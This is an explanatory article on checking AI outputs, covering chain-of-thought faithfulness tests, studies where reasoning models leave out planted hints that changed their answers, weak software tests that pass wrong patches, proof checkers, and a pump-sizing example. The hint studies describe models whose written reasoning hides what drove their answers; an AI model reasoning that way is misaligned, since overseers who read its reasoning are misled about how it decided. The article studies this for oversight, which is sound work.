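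Reading a chain of thought is a useful check only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers change the reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used three such tests in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*.

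In the truncation test, a user cuts the chain off after each step and asks the model for the answer immediately. If the model answers 25 miles to Henry's bicycle problem before locating the second stop, it didn't need that step. In the corruption test, a model inserts a mistake into one step and continues from there. Moving the second stop from mile 45 to mile 35 should change the final answer from 25 to 15. If the model still answers 25, it either corrected the mistake or wasn't relying on the chain.

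In the third test, the researchers add a hint favoring a wrong option to the user's message and measure how far accuracy falls. If the model chooses that option but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning leaves out something that determined the answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote all the sub-questions and answers in a single output. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

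| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one output | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means the model needed more of its reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

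Using separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on all three measures but the lowest accuracy of the three methods. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning. Over that baseline, using separate contexts improved accuracy only about a third as much as chain of thought did.

Separate contexts probably help against hints because a sub-question such as "When was the band formed?" doesn't contain the user's suggestion. The suggestion is still in the prompt when the model splits the question and when it gives the final answer, which may explain the remaining loss. Least-to-most prompting lacks this protection because it keeps the whole problem in every prompt. Writing sub-questions in one output made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did. There was no clear difference between the methods with another hint, in which the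 correct option in every worked example was A.

If corrupting a sub-answer changes the final answer, that sub-answer is worth checking, but an unnoticed mistake in it will also carry over into the final answer. Separate contexts therefore suit users who will read the sub-answers.

### What later tests of reasoning found

A model seems to rely more on its written steps when the problem is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had solved, put a false step into its reasoning and made it continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

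The false steps on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other benchmarks were false statements in words. Jia and Mu swapped the two kinds of error to separate their effect from that of difficulty. False statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

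On an easy problem, a flawless chain of reasoning is weak evidence of how the model got its answer, because the model would probably have reached the same answer with a flawed one. On a hard problem, the answer depends more on the steps, so mistakes in them matter more. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs generally followed false steps less often. When a model recovered from a false step, it was harder to tell whether it had ignored the step or corrected it. An AI judge classed anywhere from 4% to 89% of recoveries as ignoring the step, depending on the judge's instructions.

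Reasoning models also leave out hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

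A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Some companies, including OpenAI, don't return the thinking text, so their users see only the answers, which are less likely to mention the hint.

### Does voting make reasoning more faithful?

Mehta (2026) compared single samples with votes over 5 and 20 samples on 100 GSM8K problems in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*. For each chain of thought, Mehta asked the model for the answer without any reasoning and counted the chain as faithful if the two answers differed.

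| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

The jump in Claude's faithfulness score from 0.270 to 0.891 points to a problem in Mehta's measurement. The score is calculated for each chain and then averaged, so twenty chains from the same prompt should have about the same average score as one, with less noise. Mehta concludes that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains. But the samples are drawn separately, so Claude can't react to how many there are.

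Other numbers raise the same suspicion. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, so some of its results may be missing. The single-sample scores of 78% for GPT-5.2 and Claude are surprisingly low, since Jia and Mu measured 86.5% on GSM8K for a model with only 9 billion parameters. Mehta's program took the last number in a response if it couldn't find an answer in the expected format, so it may have marked some correct responses wrong.

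The measure captures how often reasoning changes the answer, which makes it a poor test of faithfulness. A model that can solve an easy problem without writing anything down scores 0, even if its written solution accurately describes how it reached the answer, while a model whose reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one scores 1.

The experiment gives no good reason to think that voting changes faithfulness. Voting could still favour answers whose chains are more or less faithful than average, but Mehta averaged over all the chains, and testing this would require separately scoring the ones that led to the winning answers.

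### Tests can find the one correct program

Software tests can pick out a correct answer when at least one of many samples is correct. Brown and colleagues showed this in 2024 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues that the model must resolve by editing existing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of the issues. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

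The 56% figure holds only if the user already has the right tests. SWE-bench's tests come from the code changes developers made to fix each issue, and someone facing an unsolved bug usually has no such tests. The user then has to write new tests, have a model write them, or choose between patches in some other way.

Scoring patches against a written list of requirements can work better than choosing them with model-written tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used two Qwen3 models, drawing 16 patches from each model for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing by requirements solved 40.6% of the issues with one model and 54.2% with the other, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% when choosing by generated tests.

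Choosing a patch without running tests can come close to the limit set by coverage, the share of issues with at least one correct patch. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) generated eight patches per issue with GPT-5.4 nano. A single attempt solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and coverage was 79.0%. Using other model calls to reject weak patches and compare the rest in pairs raised the success rate to 76.4%. Perfect tests could have added only 2.6 points, because 89% of the unsolved issues had no correct patch to choose. Doubling the number of patches raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

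A test can also miss a fault by checking a program's outputs too rarely. Programs in industrial controllers run in repeated scans, reading inputs and setting outputs each time. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by GPT-4o that should have shifted four bits by one place. It copied the new value into the first bit before saving the old one, so the new value spread to all four. The output was 0000 instead of 0111, but a reset two scans later hid the mistake. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

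### How wrong programs pass

In one SWE-bench task, a program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed this test but failed when the password was a number, because they didn't convert it to text.

To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong versions of each correct fix. When a wrong version passed the existing tests, the model wrote a new test to catch it. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier study that added fewer tests, found that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong on SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% on SWE-bench Lite.

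Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details of the reference solution that a correct patch might not share. They revised or removed those tests. Without the 53 tasks, there would still have been 1,683 rejections. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

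Sampling more programs doesn't make up for weak tests. Suppose each sampled program has a 2% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. With ten samples, there is a 26% chance that at least one passes. With 200, at least one almost always will. In both cases, a third of the programs that pass are wrong on average. Unreliable tests add to the problem. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different results for the same patch, so a wrong patch might eventually pass by luck.

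One remedy is to run all the passing programs on new inputs and look for differences. In the password example, trying a number as input would show which patches convert it and which don't, and the user would only have to decide which behaviour is right. If every patch makes the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) examines ways of counting such matches. If two programs give the same result on nine of ten tests, exact matching treats them as different, while partial matching gives them a similarity of 0.9. In experiments with seven open-weight models, partial matching selected correct programs more reliably than exact matching. The paper also shows that no amount of feedback from running code can make up for an ambiguous task description.

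### One accepted proof is enough

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The user states the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the model writes a proof in the same language. If Lean accepts one proof out of 100, the theorem is proved, even if the other 99 failed and no two were alike.

In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' 2026 results on a hard subset of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in formal language, single attempts succeeded 19.5% of the time. Having models judge the candidate proofs raised this to 25.0%, although 32.3% of the problems had a valid proof among their candidates. Running a proof checker on every candidate would find all of those proofs.

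The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what the user meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 15 − 45 equals 0. If somebody formalised the bicycle problem with the two stops in the wrong order, Lean could accept a valid proof that the distance between them is zero. A mathematician still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also lets an author leave gaps or add assumptions, but it can list every assumption a proof relies on.

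### Medicine has fewer automatic checks

A user can't test a diagnosis by running it, as they can with code. Confirmation may come from a later scan, a biopsy or the patient's response to treatment, and sometimes it never comes. The studies of agreement by Ding, Bahuguna and Althoubi used exam and contest questions instead of patients' records, so their error rates can't be applied directly to diagnosis or treatment. But wrong answers with high agreement were frequent on graduate science questions, which is a good reason for caution.

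Young cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong, with the errors concentrated in a few subjects, including virology and professional medicine. Some confident answers marked wrong on medical questions may therefore be correct.

In medicine, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis is much like a planted hint. If the letter is in the prompt for every sample, the samples may agree because of that suggestion. A doctor could remove it, sample again and see whether the answer changes. The doctor also needs to check the facts in the prompt, such as the patient's weight and test results, against the record, because a wrong value would affect every sample too.

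A hospital could measure how often high-agreement answers are correct on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, but it would need many cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the hospital would still find no errors in 300 such answers about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so an error-free sample of that size can't rule out a rate just below 1%. The result would also apply only to similar patients and the same model and prompt.

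### A pump that every sample makes too small

An engineer asks how much power a pump needs to push water at 2 metres per second through 100 metres of smooth pipe with an inner diameter of 5 centimetres. In this made-up example, all 40 samples assume that the flow is laminar, meaning that the water moves in orderly layers. They use the formula for the pressure lost in laminar flow,

Δ*p* = 32*μLv* / *D*²

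where *μ* is the viscosity, *L* the length, *v* the speed and *D* the diameter. With a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds, the loss is 2,560 pascals. Multiplying by the flow of 0.00393 cubic metres per second gives a power of about 10 watts. Agreement is 100%, and the arithmetic is correct.

But the flow is turbulent. The pressure loss is about 71,000 pascals, and the pump has to deliver about 280 watts to the water, 28 times as much. Some checks would reveal this, and others wouldn't:

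| Check | Result | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The formula gives pascals, as it should | No |
| Limiting cases | No flow gives no loss, but almost no viscosity also gives almost no loss at any speed | Yes, if the engineer knows that real, slightly rough pipes still resist such a fluid |
| A second method | A formula for turbulent flow gives 71,000 pascals | Yes, if the method doesn't assume laminar flow |
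| Source of the numbers | The viscosity, length and diameter are all correct | No |
| Source of the formula | A handbook limits it to Reynolds numbers below about 2,000 | Yes |
| Measurement | A gauge on a similar pipe shows a loss near 71,000 pascals | Yes |

The units check would catch other mistakes, such as using kinematic viscosity, which is measured in square metres per second. It misses this one because the formula is valid but wrongly applied.

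The second method has to be chosen with care. The general formula for pressure loss is

Δ*p* = *f* (*L*/*D*) (*ρv*²/2)

where *ρ* is the density and *f* a friction factor. For turbulent flow in a smooth pipe, *f* is about 0.018 here, which gives the correct loss. But an engineer who uses the laminar value, *f* = 64/Re, gets 2,560 pascals again. The two formulas then agree exactly because they share the assumption.

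The Reynolds number, Re, is the quickest check:

Re = *ρvD* / *μ* = 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 / 0.001 = 100,000

That is about 50 times the limit for the laminar formula. With least-to-most prompting, the model might break the problem into flow rate, pressure loss and power, and get each step right under its assumption that the flow is laminar. An engineer should notice that the list has no step for checking whether the flow is laminar or turbulent.
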